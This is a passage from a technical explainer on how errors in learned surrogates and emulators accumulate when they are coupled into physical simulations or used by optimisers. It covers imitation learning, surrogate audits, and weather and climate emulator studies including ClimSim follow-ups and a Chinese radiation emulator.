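Adding and subtracting $F(x^*_t)$ splits the difference in a second way. The one-step error is then measured at states on the reference run, as in offline tests, but $L$ becomes the sensitivity of the step with the learned component. In the first version, $L$ belongs to the original system, but the one-step error is measured at states that the component itself has brought about, which an offline test does not contain. A low offline error therefore limits the error of a rollout only when combined with information about the learned component's sensitivity.

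The recursion gives only an upper bound on the error. Chen and Deng point out that errors can grow geometrically when $L > 1$ but do not have to. $L$ describes the worst direction and the worst state. If a host multiplies differences by 1.1 in one direction and by 0.5 in another, and the component only makes errors in the second direction, the total error never exceeds 0.02, although the bound for 50 steps is 11.6. Physical limits can also stop the growth, since two positions of a pendulum can only be so far apart. A large bound therefore does not show that the coupled system will fail, but it is a reason to run a coupled test.

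### Bias and random error over time

The bound also assumes that every error pushes in the same direction. At $L = 1$, a constant bias of 0.01 produces an error of 0.50 after 50 steps. If the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, their variances add, and the total has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$, about a seventh of the error from the bias. After 5,000 steps, the bias has produced an error of 50, while the standard deviation of the total random error is about 0.7.

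For other values of $L$, independent errors give a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{L^{2n} - 1}{L^2 - 1}}.$$

After 50 steps, this is 0.02 at $L = 0.9$ and 2.6 at $L = 1.1$. Cancellation helps much less at $L = 1.1$ because the first few errors have had the most time to grow, so they dominate the total and later errors are too small to offset them.

A learned component's errors are rarely independent from step to step. A network with fixed parameters gives the same error whenever it gets the same input, and in a slowly changing host successive inputs are similar. If each error persists for ten steps before a new one replaces it, 50 steps contain only five independent errors of 0.1 each, and the standard deviation at $L = 1$ rises from 0.07 to 0.22. An emulator that slightly overheats one type of cloud acts as a biased component for as long as that cloud lasts, which is another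 reason to calculate the bias separately for each regime. Testers should also check how strongly errors at neighbouring time steps correlate.

### The limit that chaos sets

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially on average until they are as large as the system allows. The leading Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate of that growth, so a small difference grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$ over a time step $\Delta t$. If small differences in a weather model double every two days, for example, the factor for a six-hour step is $2^{1/8} \approx 1.09$.

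Training cannot safely remove this growth. Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, note that a learned map of a chaotic system has a sensitivity of at least $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$. A component with a lower sensitivity would damp differences that the real system amplifies, so it would be stable but wrong. Developers can continue training on rollouts, so that the network learns from the results of its own earlier outputs. Sankaran and colleagues describe this as a trade between one-step error and sensitivity, and their networks became less accurate over one step after such training.

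Their results also show that a model's ranking can change with the length of the run. On eight sets of physics simulations, their network with 9.5 million parameters had an average rank of 1.94 for one-step prediction, second only to a network more than 100 times its size. Over steps 21 to 60, its average rank worsened to 3.00. It won at long range only on systems that were not chaotic.

In a chaotic system, even a nearly perfect emulator eventually diverges from the reference run, as would a second run of the original program with slightly different starting values. Long tests therefore have to compare statistics, such as averages and the frequency of extremes. Testers usually evaluate climate emulators this way. Some of these emulators also become unstable in coupled runs.

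### What the Jacobian reveals

Testers can use the Jacobian $J$ of a learned map to estimate whether small errors will grow or fade, without a long run. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so a small disturbance $v$ in the current state becomes approximately $Jv$ in the next. A common summary is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $J$. If the same matrix is applied at every step, some disturbances grow when the spectral radius is above 1, and all of them eventually die away when it is below 1.

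Biswas (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy and Rollout Stability of Temporal Surrogate Models*, applied this to five types of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters. An MLP calculates the next state directly from the current one. An LSTM also keeps an internal memory, and a TCN looks at a window of past states. The remaining two, NeuralODE and CoRD, learn a rate of change and use it to update the current state in small increments. Biswas trained all five to predict one step ahead from true states, and then let them run on their own outputs. The table shows the results for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos along a line:

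| Network | One-step error | Spectral radius on true states | Growth of disturbances in rollout | Mean squared error, early steps | Mean squared error, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | medium | above 1 | large | 0.054 | 0.445 |
| LSTM | high | below 1 | large | 0.061 | 0.552 |
| TCN | high | near 1 | medium | 0.072 | 0.903 |
| NeuralODE | low | around 1 | small | 0.054 | 0.231 |
| CoRD | low | around 1 | small | 0.054 | 0.194 |

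The MLP and CoRD had the same error early in the run, but over the full run the MLP's error was more than twice CoRD's. The NeuralODE and CoRD also did best on a double pendulum and a two-dimensional fluid flow, and they still did best when Biswas tuned each type of network separately.

The LSTM's result shows that local tests can mislead. On true states its Jacobian shrank disturbances, which suggests a stable component. To measure growth in a rollout, Biswas ran the network from both an original state and a slightly disturbed one, then compared the two runs. By this measure the LSTM was among the worst. Biswas's explanation is that its large one-step errors moved it away from the true states, to states where its Jacobian may have been quite different. The Jacobian calculation also covered only the effect of the current state, while errors in an LSTM can travel through its memory as well.

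Even a complete Jacobian with a spectral radius below 1 does not guarantee that errors shrink in a single step. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has a spectral radius of 0.5 but turns a disturbance of $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$. The factor $L$ in the recursion corresponds to the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the most that it can stretch any disturbance, and here that is just over 10.

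Biswas's comparison has limits. For the two more complex systems, the networks worked on a compressed version of the state, and Biswas reported errors on the same validation trajectories used to select each network's final version. The overall pattern does agree with other work. In *CasEm*, Li, Ding and Li (2026) tested two networks on a simplified model of the atmosphere with three-hour steps. After one step, the first network's error was about half the second's (0.012 against 0.025), but after 1,000 steps it was 13 times as large (65.7 against 4.98). Neither network was usable by then, since a model that tracked only three large-scale numbers had an error of 1.09.

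Li and colleagues reduced these errors by removing part of the feedback. They added a small model that predicts a few large-scale quantities from their own past values, and used its predictions to correct the full network at each step. The full network's errors cannot enter the small model, so they cannot build up there. This correction reduced the errors after 1,000 steps from 65.7 to 4.96 and from 4.98 to 1.72. The method depends on finding quantities that the small model can predict accurately without information from the rest of the system.

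### States missing from the training data

So far the one-step error has had a fixed limit. In practice it often increases as the host moves away from the states in the training data. Suppose the error is $\varepsilon_0$ on the reference run and grows by $c$ for each unit of distance from it. The recursion becomes

$$d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + (\varepsilon_0 + c\,d_t) = (L + c)\,d_t + \varepsilon_0.$$

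A host with $L = 0.95$ would damp errors by itself, but $c = 0.1$ raises the combined factor to 1.05. For $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, this increases the bound after 50 steps from 0.18 to 2.1. An offline test at states on the reference run measures $\varepsilon_0$ but gives no information about $c$.

Researchers first worked out the consequences for imitation learning, in which a network learns to act by copying an expert, as the steering network did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. The reason is easiest to see in a pessimistic case. A learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it stays in states that the expert would visit. After its first mistake it is lost and gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at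 any particular step is at most $\varepsilon$, and a first mistake at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps spoils $T - t + 1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

At one mistake per 1,000 steps, an offline test would suggest 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task, but the sum above gives about 5.

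Some tasks really do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

This formula fits a component that must repeatedly copy a yes-or-no value and reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. After one reversal, every copy is wrong until the next reversal. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the task length almost quadruples the number of mistakes.

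### Collecting corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), that removes the quadratic growth under certain conditions. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first version of the learner on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task, sometimes with the expert taking over a share of the steps, and the developers record the states it reaches.
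3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the learner and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds they keep the version that does best in validation.

The training data come to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, together with the right way to recover from them.

The guarantee depends on $u$, the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Two runs in which the learner acts for $t$ and $t - 1$ steps before the expert takes over differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$. The learner's choice is wrong with some probability and then adds at most $u$. Summing these differences over all $T$ steps gives an extra loss of at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the average error rate on the learner's own states.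 If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$, but $u$ may be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin the whole task, and the growth is then quadratic again.

DAgger finds a version of the learner that nearly achieves this, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex training loss (one with a single, well-defined minimum). Neural networks generally don't have such a loss. The error rate on the learner's states may also be higher than the original error rate, because the learner must handle more varied situations. DAgger still did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

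The main practical difficulty is relying on a human expert. A driver would have to say how they would steer a car they are not controlling, and an early version of the learner might be too dangerous to put on a road. Emulators of existing programs avoid this problem because developers can run the original program on any state a coupled run reaches.

A less demanding option is to disturb the training inputs. Chen and Deng added random noise to each current state while training their simulator to predict the correct next state. As they increased the noise, the relative error after ten steps fell from 23.5% to 18.3%. They caution that this does not prove the learned map shrinks errors. The noisy states may also differ considerably from the states that the component's own errors produce.

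### Imitation with continuous actions

Ross and Bagnell's bound is based on the number of mistakes, which makes sense for a choice between left and right. A steering angle is continuous, so a learner will practically never match the expert's angle exactly. If every deviation counts as a mistake, the error rate is nearly 100% and the bound is uninformative, even for a learner that is always within a hundredth of a degree of the expert.

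Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the growth can then be exponential. They constructed tasks in which conditions look favourable. The expert acts smoothly and without randomness, and disturbances die away exponentially both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it. For a task of $H$ steps, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to a small value $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations. Yet for any learning method that produces a simple controller, at least one of the tasks leads to an error in use of at least

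$$C \min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{M L_\pi^2}\right\},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L_\pi$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the controller is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, although the second term caps the total.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to identify which system the learner is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that does imitate the expert risks destabilising one of the two systems. In the recursion, $L$ is below 1 for the host alone and with the expert, but above 1 with the learned controller. So a tester cannot infer from the original system's stability that the learned system will be stable.

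The result assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and cannot collect more data from the system or the expert after the demonstrations, which rules out DAgger. A simple controller depends only on the current state, varies smoothly with it, and adds at most random noise of a fixed kind. The theorem concerns worst cases, so it doesn't imply that a typical driving task behaves like this.

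Dropping an assumption can remove the problem. With action chunking, a controller commits to several actions in advance, so it reacts less often to its own errors. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of a difficult case, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which draws its action from a learned and possibly complicated distribution, did better, and choosing four or eight actions at a time improved it further. Because the system was stable by itself, all of the learned controllers eventually did worse than sending no control signal. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. However, if the system may be unstable without control, no method that relies only on a fixed set of demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

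### When an optimiser searches the surrogate

Errors can also do damage without accumulating over time. Engineers often use a surrogate to rate thousands of designs or possible actions and pick the best-rated one. This selects for good options, but also for options that the surrogate overrates.

If 100 candidates are equally good, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the candidate with the highest rating is the one with the largest positive error. The expected maximum of 100 such errors is about $2.5\sigma$, so the surrogate overrates the winner by that much on average, even though it has no bias over the whole set. A more thorough search makes the winner's rating less trustworthy, because the expected maximum rises from about $1.5\sigma$ with 10 candidates to about $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000.

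Equally good candidates are an extreme case. If their true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $\tau$, the expected overrating among 100 candidates is

$$\frac{2.5\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

When the true values vary three times as much as the errors, this is only about $0.8\sigma$, because the ranking then depends mostly on the true values. The problem is therefore worst at the end of a design process, when the remaining candidates are similar.

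In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) call this overrating the "selection tax". They prove that for $N$ candidates whose errors are unbiased and not heavy-tailed, the tax is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}$, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. For 100 candidates, this bound is $3.0\sigma$.

A search that relies on a surrogate with a high $R^2$ can still pick a bad candidate. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. The surrogate rates them all correctly except for one candidate with a true value of 0, which it rates at 1.1. Its $R^2$ is 0.9995, but a search for the highest rating picks that candidate every time. In a safety-relevant system, that candidate might be a flight path whose collision risk the surrogate badly underestimates.

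### Audits and licences for surrogates

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to test the surrogate the way the search uses it. In their audit, the tester repeatedly draws a set of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one and checks that selection with the reference. If enough selections pass, the surrogate receives a licence, which is a statement about how often its selections will fall short of a given standard. The licence applies to one trained version and one source of candidates, and it expires if either changes. The search can use the surrogate freely to suggest candidates, but only results from the reference count as evidence for a licence or for the final choice.

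Checking randomly chosen candidates is much less informative. If a surrogate seriously overrates 1% of candidates, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them. Whether the search then picks one depends on which candidates the surrogate overrates. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, two versions of the same linear model overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. In searches among 1,000 candidates, the winner was never overrated with the first version and always overrated with the second.

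Ma and Zhao tested their audit on problems where they knew the correct value of every candidate. The candidates were 1,728 configurations of two machine learning methods and 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks. Across 432 trained surrogates, they compared several measures with the loss from using the surrogate's choice instead of the best candidate. A 120-round audit had a rank correlation with this loss of 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the task. The rank correlation for $R^2$ was 0.59 to 0.80 on the configurations but 0.33 to 0.38 on the network designs.

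They also used split conformal prediction to set a minimum for each candidate, which the true value should fall below at most 20% of the time. This worked for random candidates, but for the winners of a search the true value was below the minimum in up to 99% of cases, because selection breaks exchangeability, as feedback does. Licences based on the same number of reference results failed in at most 15% of cases.

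In another experiment, Ma and Zhao changed the objective. They trained surrogates to predict how well each network design recognises one collection of images, then used them to choose designs for two other collections. The global rank correlation, which measures how well the surrogate's ordering of all candidates agrees with the true ordering, was between 0.59 and 0.70 for the original objective and between 0.61 and 0.69 for the new ones. The change did little harm, as the chosen designs were still better than about 87% of the alternatives. The audit result also barely changed. The experiment shows that global correlation can stay about the same when the objective changes, but it does not show that the audit can catch a harmful change.

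Ma and Zhao got clearer evidence that licences can expire by shifting the source of candidates towards weaker designs. Once about a fifth of the probability had moved to those designs, old licences began to fail more often than the licences allowed. New audits restored valid licences in all 48 cases.

These experiments concern the choice of machine learning models, not vehicles or reactors, and they were unusually easy to check because the full set of correct answers was available. Ma and Zhao's guarantees also cover only single decisions. A controller that uses a surrogate to choose an action at every step repeatedly selects actions that the surrogate misjudges, and each action affects the state in which it chooses the next. Ma and Zhao do not show how to certify an improvement to such a controller when an error it trusted can affect later decisions.

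## Testing emulators inside weather and climate models

Weather and climate models are good for studying the gap between offline scores and coupled behaviour because researchers can run the same host thousands of times with different emulators, and a failed run harms nobody. The results concern the quality of forecasts and simulated climates, which affects safety only indirectly, through the decisions of people such as forecasters who issue typhoon warnings and engineers who set the height of flood barriers. None of the studies below measured whether an emulator changed such a decision.

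### How an emulator joins the host

A weather model divides the atmosphere into columns of air. At every time step its dynamical core solves the equations of motion, which move air, heat and moisture from column to column. Other parts of the program, the parameterizations, work out the effects of clouds, radiation and similar processes, usually for one column at a time. Jing, Xiao and colleagues, in *Machine learning based radiation emulation*, the August 2026 version of their study of the Chinese radiation network, write one step of the original model as

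$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t) + P(x_t),$$

where $M$ stands for the dynamical core and all other processes, and $P$ for the original radiation scheme. The coupled model has the emulator $f$ in place of $P$. If $f$ heats one column too much, the extra warmth changes the wind, and the wind carries the effect to neighbouring columns. At the next step the emulator receives altered inputs in all of them.

The network also has to work with the weather model's code, which is mostly in Fortran, while developers usually train networks in Python. Jing and colleagues compiled the network into a library that the weather model calls like any other function. They chose this over running the two as separate processes because exchanging data would take time at every call.

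For a forecast of a few days, testers can check the runs with the emulator and with the original component against observations. In longer runs, where chaos rules out a day-by-day comparison, they use statistics such as the temperature error for each month or the average bias at each latitude. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different results when run twice. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, used the difference between two reference runs as an estimate of natural variability. If an emulator's error is no larger than that difference, testers cannot distinguish it from the original with this test.

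A coupled run can crash because some value becomes so extreme that the program stops. It can also suffer from simulation drift, where the program keeps running but moves further and further from the reference. A third kind of failure is bias, a steady difference from the reference, such as polar air that is two degrees too warm every year. A crash is obvious, but drift may show up only in a long run, and bias only in a comparison with a good reference. Preventing one kind of failure can cause another. For example, limits on an emulator's outputs may prevent a crash but cause a bias.

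### Offline skill did not carry over

Jing and colleagues recount that Chevallier and colleagues emulated the European forecasting centre's radiation scheme in 2000, and Krasnopolsky and colleagues did the same for an American climate model in 2005. Both emulators produced results comparable to the original schemes' about ten times faster, but their simple networks could not reproduce the entire radiation process.

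Emulators of tall storm clouds caused more trouble. In offline tests, networks trained on detailed cloud simulations outperformed the conventional schemes used in climate models. But when researchers coupled the networks to a host model, small errors compounded from step to step and many simulations crashed.

Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, looked for a way to predict these failures without a full coupled run. They replaced the network with its Jacobian $J$ around an average state and coupled it to simplified equations for gravity waves, the ripples that spread through the atmosphere after something pushes air up or down. For waves of wavelength $2\pi/k$, a small disturbance $v$ then follows

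$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (A_k + J)\,v,$$

where $A_k$ describes the motion of the wave. Each eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $A_k + J$ belongs to a pattern that grows or shrinks in proportion to $e^{\mathrm{Re}(\sigma)t}$ and travels at a speed of $|\mathrm{Im}(\sigma)|/k$. A growth rate of 0.5 per day would double a disturbance in 1.4 days and multiply it by about 3 million in 30 days, if the linear equations stayed valid that long.

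The analysis was partly successful. Climate models became unstable with networks that supported growing, travelling waves, but growing patterns that stayed in place did not cause catastrophic failures, so a positive growth rate alone was not enough to predict a crash. The method also describes only small disturbances around an average state, so it can miss a network that behaves well on average but badly in a rare storm.

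### A study of 2,970 emulators

With only a few coupled runs, researchers can't easily tell whether a network performs badly because of its design or by chance. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained 2,970 networks and coupled each one to the same climate model. The climate model simulates a planet covered by ocean, with permanent summer in the southern hemisphere and fixed sea temperatures. Each of its 8,192 grid cells contains a small, detailed cloud model, which the networks replace by predicting how much it would heat and moisten the air.

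There were nine designs with 330 networks each. Within a design, the networks differed in randomly chosen settings such as the number of layers. The standard design used relative humidity as an input and also had a memory, meaning that it received the heating and moistening rates from the previous step. Most designs included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Each coupled run was supposed to last one simulated year. The table shows seven of the designs, with absolute values calculated from the differences that Lin and colleagues report:

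| Design | Mean offline heating error (K/day) | Runs that lasted a year | Median online temperature error (K) | Rank correlation of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 43% | 3.48 | 0.86 |
| No memory | 2.50 | 10% | 4.28 | 0.31 |
| Specific instead of relative humidity | 1.96 | 17% | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| No ozone input | 1.93 | 56% | 3.69 | 0.80 |
| Trained on absolute instead of squared error | 1.91 | 75% | 4.64 | 0.71 |
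| No dropout | 1.85 | 28% | 2.51 | 0.35 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70% | 3.24 | 0.86 |

Offline error, online error and stability did not improve together, contrary to what Lin and colleagues had expected. Training on the absolute error slightly reduced the offline error and greatly improved survival, but raised the median online error by a third. Removing dropout gave the lowest offline and online errors, but survival fell from 43% to 28%. Training on three climates was the only change that improved on the standard design in every online measure, but it made no detectable difference offline, so a developer who chose designs by offline score alone would have missed it.

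Within most designs, offline error was still a good predictor of online error, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. These correlations probably make offline tests look more useful for choosing between good networks than they are. Dropout was a dominant cause of variation in both errors, so much of the correlation may come from networks with heavy dropout that did badly on both tests. Without dropout, the correlation was 0.35 for temperature and disappeared for moisture. The correlations also exclude every run that crashed, which leaves only 33 of the 330 networks in the design without memory.

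Lin and colleagues also tested the networks offline on several climates, but the results of this more demanding test correlated less strongly with online error for almost every design. Survival for a year was a limited measure of stability because errors in many surviving runs were still growing at the end.

Lin and colleagues also estimated how many networks such a comparison needs. Leaving out ozone raised the median online error by 0.21 K, and an 80% chance of detecting this would require a sample of 384 networks. For the much larger effect of dropout, 29 would be enough. Small samples can also favor the wrong design. The network with the smallest temperature biases around the globe came from the specific-humidity design, which was worse offline than the standard one and crashed more often.

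### The follow-up to the ClimSim competition

Jerry Lin also led *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, which tested whether the winning ideas from a competition to build emulators also helped in coupled runs. The competition took place in the summer of 2024 on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes. About 700 teams used a collection of climate simulations called ClimSim to train emulators of cloud processes, turbulence and radiation, and submitted more than 10,000 sets of predictions for a share of $50,000. The organisers ranked them by offline $R^2$, averaged over all outputs, and hundreds of teams scored higher than the strongest existing network, a U-Net.

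Lin and colleagues took one architecture from each of the five winning teams and added the U-Net. They trained each of the six in five configurations:

- The standard configuration used the same inputs and training settings for every architecture.
- With confidence loss, the network also learned to predict the size of its own error.
- Difference loss added a penalty for errors in the change from one height to the next.
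- Multirepresentation supplied the same inputs on three different scales.
- The expanded configuration added inputs such as latitude, recent changes caused by large-scale motion, and the heating and moistening rates from earlier steps.

With three random seeds for each combination, this made 90 networks. The host model had 384 columns, each about 11.5 degrees across, and a time step of 20 minutes. A five-year run therefore calls the network about 50 million times, compared with 1.7 million samples in the offline test.

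The winners' offline advantage nearly vanished when all the architectures had the same inputs, scaling and training. Lin and colleagues suspect that much of the original gap came from one set of outputs, the change in liquid cloud high in the atmosphere. The U-Net had predicted these outputs very badly, while competitors had assumed that any such cloud would disappear within one time step. This assumption raised a team's average score without improving the rest of the emulator.

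In the coupled runs, the same architecture could succeed in one configuration and fail in another:

| Architecture | Standard | Confidence loss | Difference loss | Multirepresentation | Expanded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | stable | stable | stable | severe drift or instability in every run | stable |
| Squeezeformer | stable | stable | stable | one crash within 100 days | crashes within 10 days |
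| Pure ResLSTM | stable | stable | one crash in year 5 | stable | larger differences between seeds |
| Pao Model | stable | one crash in year 4 | stable | severe drift or instability in every run | one of three runs completed |
| ConvNeXt | severe drift | stable | stable | severe drift or instability in every run | best temperature error |
| Encoder-Decoder LSTM | stable | one run with lasting high error | stable | stable | larger differences between seeds |

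The expanded inputs improved the offline scores of all six architectures, but those scores gave no way to predict two of the online results. Online, the expanded inputs made the Squeezeformer crash within ten simulated days, although it had the best offline scores. ConvNeXt, which drifted badly with the standard inputs, had the lowest temperature error of any architecture with the expanded ones.

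One possible reason is attention, which lets the Squeezeformer and the Pao Model link any two heights in a column directly. Lin and colleagues ask whether such networks learn unphysical links between distant heights that then fail in coupled runs. The added inputs also include the network's own recent outputs, which gives its errors another way to feed back into it. But memory clearly improved both error and stability in *Navigating the Noise*, whereas here most architectures were stable without it.

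Ten of the 18 runs with expanded inputs stopped during the fifth year because of a memory leak in the coupling software. Lin and colleagues therefore judged this configuration over four years. A test that counted every unfinished run as an emulator failure would have wrongly included these ten.

### Differences between seeds and shared biases

Retraining with a new seed hardly changed the offline scores, but in coupled runs the seed alone could determine whether a simulation completed five years or crashed. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens. If a design has a one-in-three chance of crashing with any given seed, all three runs will still succeed about 30% of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. Some designs marked "stable" in the table could therefore fail quite often. Lin and colleagues present the differences between architectures as questions for further research,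 not firm conclusions.

The biases were much more consistent than the crashes. Nearly all the coupled runs were too warm at high altitude over the poles, as several earlier studies had also found. All the architectures underestimated total water vapour, especially in the tropics. They also produced too little extreme rain, although the expanded inputs partly corrected this. For someone planning for floods, this rain bias may be worse than a crash, because the simulation finishes and looks plausible.

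Related errors also appeared in the offline tests. For example, all the networks made tropical air too moist near the surface and too dry higher up, and the error grew with rainfall. This pattern was not visible in average $R^2$, but became obvious when Lin and colleagues sorted the errors by latitude, height and rainfall. They doubt that a more sophisticated network of the same general kind would remove it, and suggest penalizing bias during training.

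The best coupled results from the 90 networks improved on the previous best by 11% for temperature and about 20% for liquid cloud, but no single network was better on every variable. Only one of the 90 beat the previous best for moisture.

Lin and colleagues conclude that stable coupled simulation is now reproducible across different architectures in this low-resolution setting with real continents. Their evidence supports this for the standard configuration, where five of the six architectures ran for five years without drift. The setting is still easy in some respects. A grid cell at the equator is almost 1,300 kilometres wide, sea temperatures follow a fixed yearly cycle, and the data cover only the present climate. All 90 networks also used a rule from earlier work that calculates from temperature how cloud divides between liquid and ice, and this rule was already known to improve coupled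 runs.

### China's radiation emulator

The China Meteorological Administration's radiation network runs in a far more detailed host, a global forecasting model with a 12.5-kilometre grid. Jing and colleagues took its training data from five-day 2022 forecasts on a 25-kilometre grid. They saved the state every 25 hours, so each sample fell an hour later in the day than the one before. They randomly selected 4.9 terabytes of training examples for sunlight and 4.2 terabytes for heat radiation, plus about a tenth as much for validation. Training the sunlight network took 68 hours on eight graphics processors.

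Jing and colleagues reported offline accuracy above 99% in most cases in the January 2026 version of their study. The August version gives a mean absolute error below 0.005 degrees per day for heating by thermal radiation and below 0.015 for heating by sunlight. However, the random split may have inflated these figures by putting similar columns of air in both the training and test data.

The first coupled test went worse. Jing and colleagues started 50 ten-day forecasts at random times in 2023, and nine of them (18%) stopped early. They traced most of the failures to conditions beyond the training data, such as typhoons and extreme cold at high latitudes. In their explanation, which follows the error recursion of the previous section, the network makes large one-step errors outside its training data and may lack the damping of the real process, in which unusually warm air radiates more heat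 and cools.

They made three main changes. To begin with, they stopped using the network's own heating rates and calculated them from its energy fluxes. If a layer of air absorbs $\Delta F$ watts per square metre more than it emits, and the pressure difference between its bottom and top is $\Delta p$, it warms at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{g}{c_p}\,\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta p},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $c_p$ is the heat capacity of air. For a surplus of 10 watts per square metre and a pressure difference of 50 hectopascals, this gives about 1.7 degrees per day. The heating now always agrees with the fluxes, even if the fluxes are wrong.

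They also set limits on each output. If the network returns $f_{\text{pred}}$, the host receives

$$\hat f = \max\big(\min(f_{\text{pred}}, f_{\max}),\, f_{\min}\big),$$

so an impossible value is replaced by the nearest permitted one.

Experience replay helped more than any other change. Jing and colleagues collected the extreme states that had caused the failures, added them to the original training data and retrained the network. They also added random noise to the training data. Replay resembles DAgger, with the original radiation code as the expert. Chen and colleagues had used a version of replay in 2025 to stabilise long simulations with an American climate model.

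After the changes, all 50 forecasts ran to the end. This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the new training data included states from the failures in those same forecasts. In a better test, the coupled model then ran once a day in real time for four months without interruption. At the old failure rate, about 22 of those roughly 120 forecasts would have failed.

### Two months of reforecasts

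A reforecast is a forecast for a past date, so testers can immediately compare it with what happened. Jing and colleagues produced reforecasts for January and July 2024 with the coupled model and compared them with the operational model's. The two models forecast large-scale weather patterns about equally well, though the coupled model did slightly worse in the northern hemisphere in January. For rain, the coupled model scored higher at some intensities and lead times and the same or lower at others. Its errors in wind speed ten metres above the ground were larger in both months.

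They also examined individual events. For Typhoon Kaemi in July 2024, the two models predicted the track and intensity about equally well, and both underestimated the heavy rain. This comparison covers only one typhoon, but it is useful because typhoons were among the conditions in which the first version of the emulator had failed.

In Jing and colleagues' timings, the emulator ran between 6.2 and 7.7 times as fast as the original code, depending on the number of processor cores, with an average of 6.7. This is less than the roughly eightfold speedup they claim. The speedup also applies only to the radiation calculation. If radiation took up 20% of a forecast's computing time, for example, a speedup of 6.7 would shorten the whole forecast by 17%. Jing and colleagues also say that the network needs retraining after changes to the host model, such as a new set of vertical levels.

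### The referee's objections

In October 2026, an anonymous referee recommended major revisions in the public review of *Machine learning based radiation emulation* (2026). The referee accepted that there had been real progress in stabilising the emulator, but was not convinced that it reproduced the original scheme closely enough for weather forecasting.

The referee's main complaint was that Jing and colleagues report mean errors over the entire globe and long periods, whereas a forecast can go wrong in one region on one day. A global mean error of 0.005 degrees per day could come from an error of 0.5 degrees per day over 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of China, and no error elsewhere. The referee asked them to report the largest errors on the scales that matter to forecasters.

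The referee also objected to descriptions of the coupled model as outperforming the operational one. The referee argued that the emulator is meant to copy the original scheme, so any difference between them is an error, even if it improves a rain score by luck. This criticism seems right for an emulator trained only on the original code's outputs. Chaos also makes the two models harder to compare. Jing and colleagues could repeat the original forecasts with very small disturbances to measure how much the scores vary because of chaos alone.

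Jing and colleagues also do not report how often the output limits changed a value during the reforecasts. The referee points out that a value at the limit is unlikely to be correct. Suppose the correct flux is 300 watts per square metre, the network returns 900 and the upper limit is 500. The host model receives 500, which may be close enough to prevent a crash but is still 200 too high. Such an error would hardly matter once in a million columns, but it would be a serious fault if it occurred in every typhoon.

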